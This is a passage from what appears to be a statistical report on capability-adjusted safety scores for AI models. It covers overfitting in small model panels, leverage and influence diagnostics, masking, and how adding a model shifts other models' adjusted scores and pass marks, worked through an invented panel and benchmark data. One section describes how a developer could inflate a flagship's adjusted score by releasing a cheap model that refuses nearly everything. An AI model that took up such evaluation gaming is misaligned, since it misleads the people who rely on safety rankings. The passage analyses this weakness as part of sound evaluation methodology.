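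The 95% intervals also assume that the models' distances from the line are normally distributed. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees 95% coverage only for an interval that extends about 4.5 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The interval for the slope would then run from −0.23 to 1.23, even if the scatter were known to be exactly 8 points. Real data seldom need an interval this wide, but 24 models are too few to check this well.

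### How a line overfits

A regression overfits when it follows chance patterns in its data that will not recur in new data. A line fitted to only two models passes through both, so both residuals are zero whatever the models are like, and scatter can't be estimated without a third model. With $n$ models, a straight line leaves $n-2$ degrees of freedom, the divisor in the formula for scatter, and each extra predictor uses up one more.

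A common measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variance in safety scores that the predictors explain, which is 0.30 in the invented panel. It rises even when an analyst adds predictors that have nothing to do with safety. If all $p$ predictors are useless, a formula that Riley and colleagues use gives an expected R-squared of

$$\frac{p}{n-1}.$$

With 24 models and five useless predictors, the average R-squared is 5/23, or 0.22. If scores are normally distributed, about one panel in twenty would have an R-squared above 0.43 by chance, well above the R-squared for capability in the invented panel.

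A single control variable can add five predictors. To control for which of six developers made each model, an analyst needs five yes-or-no variables, since a model from none of the first five developers must be from the sixth.

Overfitting also makes the panel's own models look closer to the line than new models will. Averaged over the panel, the variance of the line's height is $2\sigma^2/n$. A new model with the same capability as one in the panel differs from the line because of its own distance from the population line and because of the line's error. The variance of the difference is therefore $\sigma^2(1+2/n)$ on average. For models in the panel, the fit has already moved the line towards their scores, and their average squared residual is only $\sigma^2(1-2/n)$. If the fit estimates $k$ numbers including the intercept, the ratio of the two is

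$$\frac{n+k}{n-k}.$$

With capability as the only predictor, the ratio is 26/22, or 1.18. With five predictors it is 30/18, or 1.67.

| Predictors | Expected R-squared if all are useless | New-model error variance divided by in-sample error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 3.36 |

If the true scatter were 8 points, the models in a panel fitted with five predictors would typically lie 6.9 points from the line, and new models would typically lie 8.9 points from it. A new model would therefore tend to lie about 30% farther from the line than the older ones, only because the line was not fitted to it. If capability were the only predictor, the difference would be about 9%. These figures assume that the new models are similar in capability to the old ones, and the gap is wider for models beyond the panel's range.

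The last row of the table applies to an analyst who predicts safety directly from twelve capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also use twelve benchmarks, but their capability score counts as one predictor because they computed it without using any safety results. Riley and colleagues recommend reducing the number of predictors this way when a sample is too small, provided the method doesn't use the outcome.

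### Choices made after seeing the data

The formulas count only the predictors in the final fit, but an analyst may have tried many others. Researchers have summarised capability with a principal component and with an average of two benchmarks, and both are defensible. The analyst could fit a straight line, a curve with a squared term or a curve that levels off near the maximum score. They might also control for release date, whether the weights are public and whether the model reasons before answering. With two capability scores, three shapes and three controls that can each be included or left out, there are $2 \times 3 \times 8 = 48$ possible fits.

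Suppose the analyst tries all 48 and reports the one with the highest R-squared. If that fit is a straight line with no controls, the formula still subtracts only two degrees of freedom, even though the search had many more chances to fit noise. In a simpler case, an analyst tests five unrelated, useless controls one at a time at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one appears to matter is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. With twenty controls, it is 64%.

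Adjusted R-squared, which corrects R-squared for the number of predictors, lowers the invented panel's figure from 0.30 to 0.27. It does not solve this problem, because it too counts only the predictors in the reported fit. Riley and colleagues therefore define $p$ as the number of predictor parameters an analyst considered, including those later dropped.

An analyst may also choose a fit because of its result for one model. For example, a developer might compare several reasonable adjustments and publish the one most favorable to its own model, which may not improve R-squared. The published standard error would not show that the developer had tried the others. The error is also partly systematic, because the choice always favors the same model.

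A more complex fit is sometimes right, because real relations can curve and some controls matter. But with few models, estimating a curve can add more error than wrongly using a straight line. Shalizi notes that a small sample can justify accepting some systematic error to make the fit less sensitive to noise. In the invented panel, a squared term would raise the ratio of new-model to in-sample error variance from 1.18 to 1.29, so it would improve predictions only if the true relation curved enough to offset that increase.

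### What happens as the number of models grows

Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, measured how prediction improves with more models. They used public leaderboard scores for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each of four benchmarks, they predicted a model's score from its scores on 13 or 14 other benchmarks. They fitted the relationship on between 1 and 128 models, tested it on the remaining models, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table gives the average size of the error, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

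| Benchmark predicted | 1 model | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench | 0.114 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| ScienceQA | 0.168 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| TextVQA | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.102 | not tested |
| BLINK | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The errors flattened out beyond 64 models, so a panel of 24 is in the range where adding models still reduced the error. For the three benchmarks tested up to 128 models, the error was 23% to 39% higher with 16 models than with 128, and 13% to 15% higher with 32. The remaining error at 128 models probably comes mostly from differences that the other benchmarks cannot predict.

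Predictions from a line with one predictor should stop improving at a smaller number of models, because the line has far fewer weights to fit. Ok and colleagues had 13 or 14 predictors and used ridge regression, which limits overfitting by pulling the fitted weights towards zero. They also split the models at random, so the training and test models came from the same pool. This is an easier test than predicting a new generation of stronger models. Bowyer and colleagues found that the number of models mattered in a similar way when they predicted benchmark scores from a subset of questions. Their regression methods did poorly with very few models but gave the best results with 30 or 50.

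A fitted line can predict safety scores about as well as any line could and still give unreliable adjusted scores for the strongest models. For a single-predictor line, the formulas imply that having 24 models instead of an unlimited number raises the typical prediction error by only about 4%. The increase is small because most of the prediction error usually comes from the model's own distance from the population line, which is unavoidable in prediction. A capability-adjusted score is meant to measure that distance, and error in the fitted line makes the measurement less accurate. At a capability of 80 in the invented panel, the line error has a variance of 26.7, compared with 64 for the real differences between models.

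### Are two models per predictor enough?

Austin and Steyerberg (2015), in *The number of subjects per variable required in linear regression analyses*, concluded that two subjects per variable are enough to estimate regression coefficients, standard errors and confidence intervals adequately. By that rule, 24 models would seem to be plenty, since they could support twelve predictors.

Austin and Steyerberg used records of 6,982 heart failure patients in Ontario to fit one regression for blood pressure and another for heart rate, each with 13 coefficients besides the intercept. They treated these coefficients as the true values. They then drew random samples of patients, simulated new outcomes from the coefficients and fitted the regressions again, up to a million times for each sample size. The smallest samples had 26 patients, close to the size of a panel of frontier models.

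Even at that size, the average estimate was within 10% of the true value for nearly all coefficients, and the largest average error was 14.3%. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These results agree with the algebra above, in which the fitted slope is right on average for any number of models.

But an estimate that is right on average can be far off in any single sample, and an analyst has only one panel. Consider three models with capability scores of 40, 50 and 60, a fitted slope of 0.5 and a scatter of 8. Only one degree of freedom remains, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from −6.7 to 7.7. Least squares is still unbiased here, and such intervals contain the true slope 95% of the time if the assumptions hold, but they are too wide to be useful. With one predictor and two models, as the rule would allow, the line passes through both points and its error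 cannot be estimated.

Austin and Steyerberg state that adequate statistical power requires more than two subjects per variable, and they don't claim that two give precise estimates. They studied only regressions specified in advance, so their result does not apply when an analyst searches for the best fit. They also found that R-squared was badly inflated in small samples. Even with 20 subjects per variable, it was 15% too high for blood pressure and 43% too high for heart rate.

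Hanley (2016) replied to their paper in *Simple and multiple linear regression*, which distinguished two uses of regression. Some researchers want a single coefficient, such as the effect of an exposure on health, while others want the average outcome for people with a given profile. Hanley argued that the two-subjects rule works well for neither and recommended working from the variance formulas. Capability adjustment is the second use, because it requires estimating the average safety score of models at a given capability.

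Riley and colleagues tested the rule on a planned model for predicting lung function from 25 predictor parameters, where two subjects per parameter would mean a sample of 50. They calculated that the fitted effects from that sample would have to be multiplied by about 0.51 to predict well for new patients, which they call substantial overfitting. The effects need shrinking because errors in estimating them make the predictions too extreme, even though each estimate is right on average. Riley and colleagues' own criteria required 918 subjects.

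Those criteria are easier to meet with a single predictor. Riley and colleagues want R-squared to exceed its adjusted value by no more than 0.05, and in the invented panel the difference is 0.03. They also suggest estimating the average outcome to within 10%, which is 6 points for an average of 60, and the panel's margin is ±3.4 points. The panel clearly fails only the criterion for estimating the scatter precisely. So a line with one predictor chosen in advance barely overfits with 24 models. Its main weakness is imprecision, and a 10% tolerance is too generous when the adjusted score is itself only 6 points.

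Rules of thumb offer little help in choosing a better number, because those that Austin and Steyerberg discuss for a regression with one predictor range from 2 observations to 200. Following Hanley's advice, an analyst can instead choose how precise the line should be at a given capability and solve the formula for $n$. With the invented panel's scatter and range, an interval of ±3 points would take about 30 independent models at average capability, 140 at a capability of 70 and 275 at a capability of 80.

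## Why do the most capable models pull the line towards themselves?

In the invented panel, the fitted line is accurate to ±3.4 points at average capability but only to ±10.7 points at a capability of 80. A model at that end of the range also pulls the line towards itself, because its own safety score affects the line much more than it would in the middle. If that score is unusual for the model's capability, the line moves part of the way towards it, so the capability-adjusted score tends to be too close to zero.

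### How much of the prediction is the model's own score

Suppose the safety score of model $i$ rose by one point while everything else stayed the same. The panel's average safety score would rise by $1/n$, which lifts the whole line. The slope would change too, by $(x_i-\bar{x})/S_{xx}$, where $S_{xx}$ stands for $\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2$. The line turns around the point of averages, so at the model's own capability the new slope adds another $(x_i-\bar{x})^2/S_{xx}$. The total rise in the model's predicted score is its leverage:

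$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}.$$

The $1/n$ term is the same for every model, while the other term grows with the square of the model's distance from average capability. A model $z$ standard deviations from the average has leverage $(1+z^2)/n$, so a model three standard deviations out has ten times the leverage of a model at the average.

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, showed how to use leverage to find the points a regression is most sensitive to. The hat matrix is the table of weights that turns the observed scores $y$ into the fitted scores $\hat{y}$, and leverages are the entries on its diagonal. The formula for leverage does not use safety scores, so an analyst can calculate every model's leverage before running any safety tests.

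For a straight line, the leverages in a panel always sum to 2, the number of estimated coefficients, so their average is $2/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any point with more than twice the average leverage. In the invented panel, the average is 0.083 and the threshold is 0.167. Model B, with a capability of 40, has exactly average leverage. Model A, with a capability of 70, is over the threshold at 0.208, and a model at 80 would have a leverage of 0.417. The panel would need 120 models to reduce the leverage of a model that far from the average capability, three standard deviations, to 0.083.

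Leverage also determines how precise the line is. At the capability of a model in the panel, the standard error of the line's height, given in the previous section, is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$.

### Why an extreme model looks more ordinary than it is

If a model's safety score rises by one point, its predicted score rises by $h$, so its residual rises by only $1-h$. For a model at a capability of 80 in the invented panel, $1-h$ is 0.58. If that model is really 10 points less safe than the norm for its capability, its residual will average only −5.8, because its low score pulls the line down by 4.2 points at that capability.

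The other models' distances from the population line affect the residual as well. In terms of those distances, the residual of model $i$ is $(1-h_i)\varepsilon_i$ minus a weighted sum of the other $\varepsilon_j$, and the squares of the other models' weights add up to $h_i(1-h_i)$. If the models are independent with equal scatter, the variance of the residual is

$$\sigma^2\left[(1-h_i)^2 + h_i(1-h_i)\right] = \sigma^2(1-h_i).$$

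Models with higher leverage tend to have smaller residuals, even if their true distance from the population line varies as much as any other model's. The table shows this for models in the invented panel, assuming a true scatter of 8 points.

| Capability score | Leverage | Average residual of a model truly 10 points above the norm | Typical size of a residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
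| 60 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 70 | 0.21 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

If two models are equally unsafe for their capability, the one at the edge of the panel will therefore tend to get a better adjusted score, so an analyst who ranks models by their residuals isn't treating them equally.

### Leaving a model out of its own comparison

An obvious check is to fit the line without the model and see how far its score lies from the new line. Call that distance $d$. If the model's score had been exactly on the new line, adding it back would have changed nothing. Its actual score is $d$ points higher, so adding it back raises the line by $h_i d$ at that capability and leaves a residual of $e_i = d - h_i d$. The leave-one-out residual is therefore

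$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i},$$

and the analyst can calculate it without refitting anything. Hoaglin and Welsch point out that the statistician David Allen had already used these residuals in 1974 as the basis of a method for choosing predictors.

Model A's ordinary residual of +6 becomes +7.6, and model B's goes from +9 to +9.8. B is still ahead, but its lead shrinks from 3 points to 2.2 because the ordinary residuals understated A's distance more than B's.

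A model with a large leave-one-out residual breaks the pattern set by the others. To judge whether this residual is large, Hoaglin and Welsch divide it by its standard error, which gives the studentized residual. If the errors are normally distributed, the studentized residual follows a t distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom.

Breaking the pattern is different from changing the line. A model at exactly average capability can be wildly unsafe and leave the slope untouched. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much the whole fit depends on one point. Cook's distance is the sum of the squared changes in all $n$ fitted values when the analyst deletes a model, divided by $2s^2$, where $s$ is the scatter. For a straight line it equals

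$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

A model's influence on the line is large if it has both a sizeable residual and high leverage, or an extreme value of either. In one of Cook's hypothetical examples, a point with a leverage of 0.9 that is one standard error off the line has the same influence as a point with a leverage of 0.25 that is 5.2 standard errors off.

Cook judged the size of the distance by comparing it with the confidence region for the coefficients, which is the set of intercepts and slopes that are plausible given the data. Cook suggested that deleting any one point should ideally keep the fit well within the 10% region, and that a move to the edge of the 50% region may be cause for concern. The distances for models A and B are 0.09 and 0.06. In a panel of 24, the edge of the 10% region is at 0.11, so both distances are acceptable.

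Cook also analyzed 16 years of US employment data with six economic predictors, a data set about the size of a frontier panel. The most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. It had neither the largest studentized residual nor the highest leverage, so checking either measure alone would have missed it.

### An extreme model can make the line better

A model with high leverage can move the line, but it has little effect if it lies on the trend. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) shows this with simulated data in which the main group of points has a fitted slope of 1.96. Adding a point far outside the group but on the trend changes the slope to 2.00. Adding instead a point whose values are ordinary on each axis but whose combination is off the trend changes it to 1.69.

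A model whose capability is far from the others' also makes the slope estimate more precise if it lies on the trend, because it widens the range of capability. If the invented panel includes a model at a capability of 80, deleting it raises the standard error of the slope from 0.16 to 0.21. Statisticians call such cases good leverage points, which SAS's *Diagnostic Plots for Robust Regression*, a software manual, defines as points close to the regression plane that improve the precision of the coefficients.

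A small residual doesn't prove that a point follows the same trend as the others, because a point with enough leverage pulls the fitted line close to itself. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt et al., 2024) simulates 1,000 points with a slope of −1, then adds one point at a million on both axes. The fitted slope becomes almost exactly +1, and the line runs almost straight through the added point. A leave-one-out residual would reveal the problem, because the line fitted to the other 1,000 points slopes the opposite way.

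### When two extreme models hide each other

Leaving out one model at a time can fail to detect unusual models when two of them are close together, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose 22 models lie exactly on the line $35 + 0.5x$, with an average capability of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Two more models have a capability of 80, and each is 20 points safer than the line predicts. Two flagship models from one very cautious developer could look like this.

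Together the two models raise the line by 9.5 points at their own capability, so each has a residual of +10.5 instead of the true +20. Deleting one of them lowers the line by only 3.3 points, because the other still raises it, so the leave-one-out residual is +13.8. Deleting both lowers the line by the full 9.5 points and recovers the true residual.

The effect can be much stronger. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a one-predictor regression without an intercept, the combined effect of deleting two such points separately shrinks to zero as the points move farther out. Deleting both together can still change the slope substantially. In one of their simulations, ten distant points out of 1,010 turned a slope of −0.99 into +0.52. Methods that added up the effects of single deletions missed the ten points, but repeatedly deleting the most influential point and refitting the line found them.

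Roberts, Martin and Zheng (2015), in *An Adaptive, Automatic Multiple-Case Deletion Technique for Detecting Influence in Regression*, warn that masking can make Cook's distance miss influential points too, since it also deletes one point at a time. Large data sets contain too many groups of points to check them all, but a panel of 24 models has only 276 pairs, and a computer can refit the line without each pair almost instantly.

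### A real panel with o3-mini at the edge

Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks lists AgentHarm safety scores, which run from 0 to 1, and developer-reported GPQA accuracy for 18 models. The figures below were calculated for this report from that table, using GPQA accuracy as the capability score. Wang and colleagues did not fit this line.

The models' average GPQA accuracy is 49.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest, at 77.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 68.3%. The sum of squared deviations is 3,293, so the leverage of o3-mini is

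$$\frac{1}{18} + \frac{(77.2-49.1)^2}{3{,}293} = 0.30.$$

The average leverage in this panel is 0.11, and o3-mini is the only model above twice that. Its safety score of 0.77 is fairly high, so it raises the right-hand end of the line.

| | All 18 models | Without o3-mini | Without Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per GPQA point | 0.0023 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 |
| 95% interval for the slope | −0.0054 to 0.0100 | −0.0085 to 0.0097 | −0.0026 to 0.0123 |
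| Distance of o3-mini from the line | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Distance of GPT-4.1 from the line | −0.002 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Without o3-mini, the slope falls by three quarters. GPT-4.1, which was almost exactly on the line, is now 0.04 above it, although neither its safety score nor its GPQA accuracy has changed. The adjusted score of o3-mini is +0.20 when it is left out of the panel and +0.14 when it is included, so including it reduces its distance from the line by 30%.

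Neither slope is distinguishable from zero, and GPQA accuracy explains only about 2% of the variance in safety. The change in GPT-4.1's score is also small compared with the scatter of 0.21. The change would matter for ranking the models or reporting whether each is above or below the norm, but GPT-4.1's safety is ordinary for its capability on either line.

Llama-3.1-8B, at the other end of the panel, has the greatest influence on the line. Its GPQA accuracy is only 30.4%, but its safety score of 0.89 is the highest. Its leverage is 0.16, about half that of o3-mini, but it is much farther from the line. Cook's distance is 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.14 for o3-mini, which means that deleting each model moves the fitted coefficients to the edge of the 30% and 13% confidence regions, respectively. Deleting Llama-3.1-8B doubles the slope. o3-mini has a studentized residual of only 0.8, so it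 is not an outlier and affects the slope mainly through its leverage.

This panel also has some masking. Claude 3 Haiku is close to Llama-3.1-8B, with a GPQA accuracy of 33.3% and a safety score of 0.81. Deleting either model alone leaves the slope indistinguishable from zero. Deleting both raises it to 0.0072, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.0142, which would count as a statistically significant rise in safety with capability. This is weak evidence for the rise, because there are 153 possible pairs among the 18 models and this one was an obvious choice only after seeing the scores. Still, whether the panel appears to show a trend depends on two weak models.

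### Why the newest frontier model is usually at the edge

Developers generally release new flagship models because they are more capable than the old ones. A panel's average capability reflects models released over several years, so the newest frontier model usually starts at or near the top of the range. It is also the model whose adjusted score people most want, because they are deciding whether to release, use or regulate it. The line is least certain and the residual is most compressed for that model.

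In a recent example, Iranmanesh and colleagues scored 15 models on whether users could act on the models' advice. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, with 4.17 out of 5, ahead of two models at 3.63. They call this score "Capability", but it measures how feasible the advice is within their benchmark, so it is only a stand-in for general ability here. In this report's regression of advice safety on that score, GPT-6.1 Sol has a leverage of 0.27, twice the average of 0.13.

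GPT-6.1 Sol also had the highest safety score of the 15 models, at 3.08. The line predicts an even higher score for a model that capable, so GPT-6.1 Sol has a residual of −0.18, or −0.25 when the line is fitted without it. GPT-6.1 Sol may be less safe than expected for its capability, or the true relation between capability and safety may level off at the top. The panel can't show which explanation is right, because it has only one model with a capability score above 3.63.

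### Why deleting the extreme model is no cure

*Lecture 20* ranks the reasons for deleting a data point. The best reason is that the value is wrong, like a patient's recorded temperature of 200 degrees. The second best is evidence that the point belongs to a different population from the one under study. It is a weaker reason that the point looks odd, and weaker still that it spoils an otherwise good fit. In one of the lecture's examples, a group of points look like outliers from a straight line but fit perfectly on the curve that generated all the data.

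Wang and colleagues note that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by being incompetent. An analyst interested in models that could complete the tasks might therefore reasonably exclude Llama-3.1-8B, provided the rule for exclusion doesn't depend on the result. By the same reasoning, the analyst would keep a frontier model, because it belongs to the population they want to learn about.

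Deleting o3-mini, the most capable model, also makes Gemini 2.5 Flash the most capable one left. Its leverage rises from 0.17 to 0.24, just over twice the new average, and the standard error of the slope rises from 0.0037 to 0.0043.

The leave-one-out residual avoids the compression, but it measures the deleted model against a line extended beyond the remaining models to that model's capability. Its variance is $\sigma^2/(1-h)$, so for a model at a capability of 80 in the invented panel, its typical size is 10.5 points, compared with a true scatter of 8. For o3-mini, the line through the other 17 models predicts a safety score of 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.86. Its leave-one-out adjusted score of +0.20 could therefore be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.50.

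## What happens to the other models' scores when a new model is added?

Removing o3-mini from the AgentHarm panel raised GPT-4.1's adjusted score by 0.04, although GPT-4.1 itself had not changed. Adding a new model to a panel also changes the older models' capability-adjusted scores, because those scores are distances from a fitted line and the new model moves that line.

### The update rule

Suppose the new model has capability score $x_0$ and lies a distance $e$ above the old line. Let $r$ be its residual after the analyst refits the line to include it. Least squares requires the residuals in the enlarged panel to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with capability, so the older models' residuals have to offset $r$. The line therefore rises by $r/n$ at the old panel's average capability, and its slope increases by $(x_0-\bar{x})\,r/S_{xx}$, where $n$, $\bar{x}$ and $S_{xx}$ describe the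 panel before the new model was added.

At the newcomer's own capability, these two changes raise the line by $g \times r$, where

$$g = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}.$$

This is the formula for leverage, applied to a model that is not yet in the panel. The original distance $e$ is the remaining residual plus the rise in the line, or $r + gr$, so $r = e/(1+g)$. At any capability $x$, the line therefore moves by

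$$\left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})(x_0-\bar{x})}{S_{xx}}\right]\frac{e}{1+g}.$$

Adding a model can shift the fitted line that predicts safety scores from capability. An existing model's adjusted score changes by as much as the line moves at that model's capability level, but in the opposite direction. A new model exactly on the old line changes no existing model's score. A new model of average capability that is off the old line moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, so every existing model's score changes by the same amount.

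The rule is nearly as old as least squares. Gauss described it briefly in the 1820s, as Pollock recounts in *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics* (2005), but statisticians ignored it for almost a century and a half. Plackett rediscovered it in 1950, and so did Kalman in 1960 while working on control theory.

### A safe and capable newcomer

In the invented panel of 24 models, suppose a new model arrives with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 95. The old line predicts 75, so $e = 20$. The other quantities are

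$$g = \frac{1}{24} + \frac{30^2}{2{,}400} = 0.417, \qquad \frac{e}{1+g} = \frac{20}{1.417} = 14.1.$$

Adding the new model to the panel raises the slope from 0.50 to 0.68 and shrinks the new model's residual from 20 to 14.1. The table shows the effect on the models already in the panel.

| Capability score | Old predicted safety score | New predicted safety score | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
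| 30 | 50 | 47.1 | +2.9 |
| 40 | 55 | 53.8 | +1.2 |
| 50 | 60 | 60.6 | −0.6 |
| 60 | 65 | 67.4 | −2.4 |
| 70 | 70 | 74.1 | −4.1 |
| 80 | 75 | 80.9 | −5.9 |

A model at a capability of 70 that was 3 points safer than predicted is now 1.1 points less safe than predicted. A model at 30 that was 2 points less safe than predicted is now 0.9 points safer. Both scores changed sign even though neither model answered any new questions. The old and new prediction lines cross at a capability of 46.7, slightly below the old average, so only a model at exactly that capability keeps its score.

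The scatter also grows, from 8 points to 8.6. If the analyst publishes residuals as multiples of the scatter, as is common when looking for unusual models, every older model looks a little more ordinary.

### How large the shifts usually are

The new model's distance of 20 points from the old line is unusually large. If the true scatter is 8 points, a new model at a capability of 80 will typically lie 9.5 points from that line, counting both its own distance from the population line and the error in the old line. About one in twenty such models would lie 20 or more points away. A more typical new model at the same capability would move the adjusted scores of models at a capability of 70 by 2.0 points and of models at 30 by 1.4.

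Adding a model changes the other models' scores less when the panel is larger. With 96 models spread over the same range, the new model that was 20 points above the line would lower the score of a model at 70 by 1.3 points instead of 4.1.

But small shifts add up as more models are added. If the models are independent and the population line doesn't change, the refitted line eventually settles on it. The sum of all future shifts at a given capability is therefore the panel's current line error with the sign reversed. At a capability of 70, the standard error of the line is 3.7 points, so a model's adjusted score will typically move by about 3.7 points in total before it settles. Doubling the panel to 48 models with the same range would typically account for 2.6 points of that movement. Line error can't be seen in a single panel, but it shows up as changes in the adjusted scores when the panel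 grows.

### When the capability scores change too

The update rule treats the older models' capability scores as fixed. If the analyst calculates those scores from the panel, by rescaling benchmarks and taking principal component weights as Ren and colleagues did, adding a model changes them too.

Much of this change doesn't affect the residuals. If every capability score rises by 5 points, or doubles, least squares adjusts the intercept and slope to compensate, and every predicted safety score stays the same. Residuals change only if the relative spacing of the models' capability scores changes, which happens when some benchmarks gain weight relative to others.

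When a capability score is the first principal component of two positively correlated benchmarks, it always weights their standardized results equally. Suppose 24 models average 50 on both benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10, and a new model scores 90 on the first and 60 on the second. The standard deviation rises to 12.5 on the first benchmark and barely changes on the second, so a point on the first is now worth only 80% as much as a point on the second.

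Before the new model was added, a model with results of 60 and 50 had the same capability score as a model with 50 and 60. Now the second model ranks higher. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.7, the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation in capability, which on the invented panel's scale is about 1 point of capability, or half a point of predicted safety. Even this lopsided new model changes scores much less through the capability scale than the safe new model did by tilting the line.

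The effect was small in Wang and colleagues' data. They correlated capability with how well 21 models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. When they recalculated the capability scale on a panel almost twice as large, the correlation for the same 21 models changed only from −0.44 to −0.45. This is a rank correlation, so it may not reflect small score changes that left the models in the same order. Their scale also used only two benchmarks.

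Larger changes in weights can matter more. *BenchScope* (2026) replaced the equal weights in a six-benchmark ranking with random ones. The top model changed in 19% of trials when the weights varied moderately and in 38% when they varied freely. Dropping one benchmark that largely duplicated another moved the top model to fourth place. Adding one model would seldom change the weights this much, but analysts often replace old benchmarks when they update a panel, because the newest models get nearly everything right on them.

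Epoch AI calculates its capability index in another way, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The expected result of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply results rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together. A new model's results can therefore revise the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes what an older model's result on it implies about that model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed."

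Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, which prevents the capability scale from shifting or stretching as a whole. This makes published capability scores easier to compare over time, but it does little for adjusted safety scores, because least squares would have compensated for those changes anyway. The other models' scores can still move relative to these two.

### Why models of equal capability keep the same gap

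Some comparisons survive any refit. The difference between the residuals of models $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_i - e_j = (y_i-y_j) - b_1(x_i-x_j).$$

Subtracting one model's residual from another's cancels the intercept. If the two models have equal capability, it also cancels the slope term, leaving only the difference between their safety scores. For example, two models with a capability of 70 and safety scores of 76 and 68 have residuals 8 points apart both before and after the new model is added, because adding it lowers both residuals by 4.1 points. The same holds if the analyst fits a curve instead of a line, provided capability is still the only predictor.

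Adding a model can change the gap between the adjusted scores of two models that differ in capability. In the example, the slope rose by 0.18, so the gap changes by 0.18 points for each point of capability between them. That is 0.9 points for models 5 points apart in capability and 5.3 for models 30 points apart. Model B, with a capability of 40, led model A, with a capability of 70, by 3 points after adjustment, and adding the new model increases that lead to 8.3 points.

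Adding a new model doesn't change the comparison between two equally capable models, but that comparison doesn't need the fitted line, because subtracting their raw safety scores gives the same answer. Capability adjustment is useful only for comparing models that differ in capability, and a new model can change those comparisons.

The gap between two models with equal capability scores still includes item noise from both safety scores. If the two models earned their equal capability scores through different strengths, the gap may also change when the analyst recalculates the capability scale, as in the two-benchmark example. If the analyst adds a second predictor, such as release date, the gap stays fixed only for models that match on both predictors.

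### Rankings that depend on a third model

If the new model had instead scored 55 on safety, 20 points below the old line, the slope would have fallen to 0.32. Model A's adjusted score would have risen to +10.1 and model B's would have dropped to +7.8, putting A ahead. The ranking of two older models can therefore depend on a third model's safety score.

This violates what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the idea to benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models across a set of tasks. In one example with nine tasks, two of three models are tied for first place. A fourth model then joins and loses to one of the leaders on all nine tasks but to the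 other on only six, which breaks the tie even though the original models' results are the same as before.

Zhang and Hardt found the same behavior in HELM, a widely used set of language model tests. They took the top 20% of models and added weaker models from the remaining 80%, which changed the order within the top group.

Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' average raw scores, because each average uses only that model's own results. Capability adjustment starts from such scores but makes them depend on the other models through the slope of the line fitted to all of them. A model's effect on the slope grows with its distance from average capability, so the models that shift a score most aren't necessarily those closest to it in capability.

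This dependence also gives developers a way to manipulate a ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a similar strategy on more than 100,000 human votes comparing 55 chat models. For each model, they looked for the competitor that would help it most if duplicated, then added ten copies of that competitor. Models usually rose by one to seven places, but one rose 15, from 19th to fourth.

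That result comes from a ranking based on pairwise votes, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a fitted line, but the update rule shows that adding a single model could be enough to change another model's score. Suppose a developer has a flagship with a capability of 70 in the invented panel and also releases a small model with a capability of 20. The small model refuses almost everything and scores 65 on safety, where the line predicts 45. Adding it flattens the line and raises the flagship's adjusted score by 2.9 points. Small models are cheap to train, and it is easy to make one refuse nearly everything.

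Adding a model can raise another model's adjusted score without any developer intending it. In the AgentHarm panel, for example, including the weak but high-scoring Llama-3.1-8B raises o3-mini's adjusted score.

### Pass marks that move

Suppose a company will deploy only models with an adjusted score of at least zero. In the invented panel, a model with a capability of 70 needs a raw safety score of 70 to pass. After the new model is added, the requirement rises to 74.1, so a model that passed with 73 now fails because a competitor released a safer one. At a capability of 30, the requirement drops from 50 to 47.1, so a model that failed with 48 now passes.

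A more lenient pass mark, such as −5, doesn't solve this, because the raw score needed to pass still moves with the line. A model's adjusted score is fairly certain to stay above the mark only if it exceeds the mark by the line's margin of error, which is 7.6 points at a capability of 70.

A moving requirement is also awkward for a rule with legal or commercial force, because a developer can't know before training a model what safety score it will need. That score depends on what other developers release in the meantime. A pass mark on the raw safety score would avoid this, but would not account for capability.

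### Claims of progress

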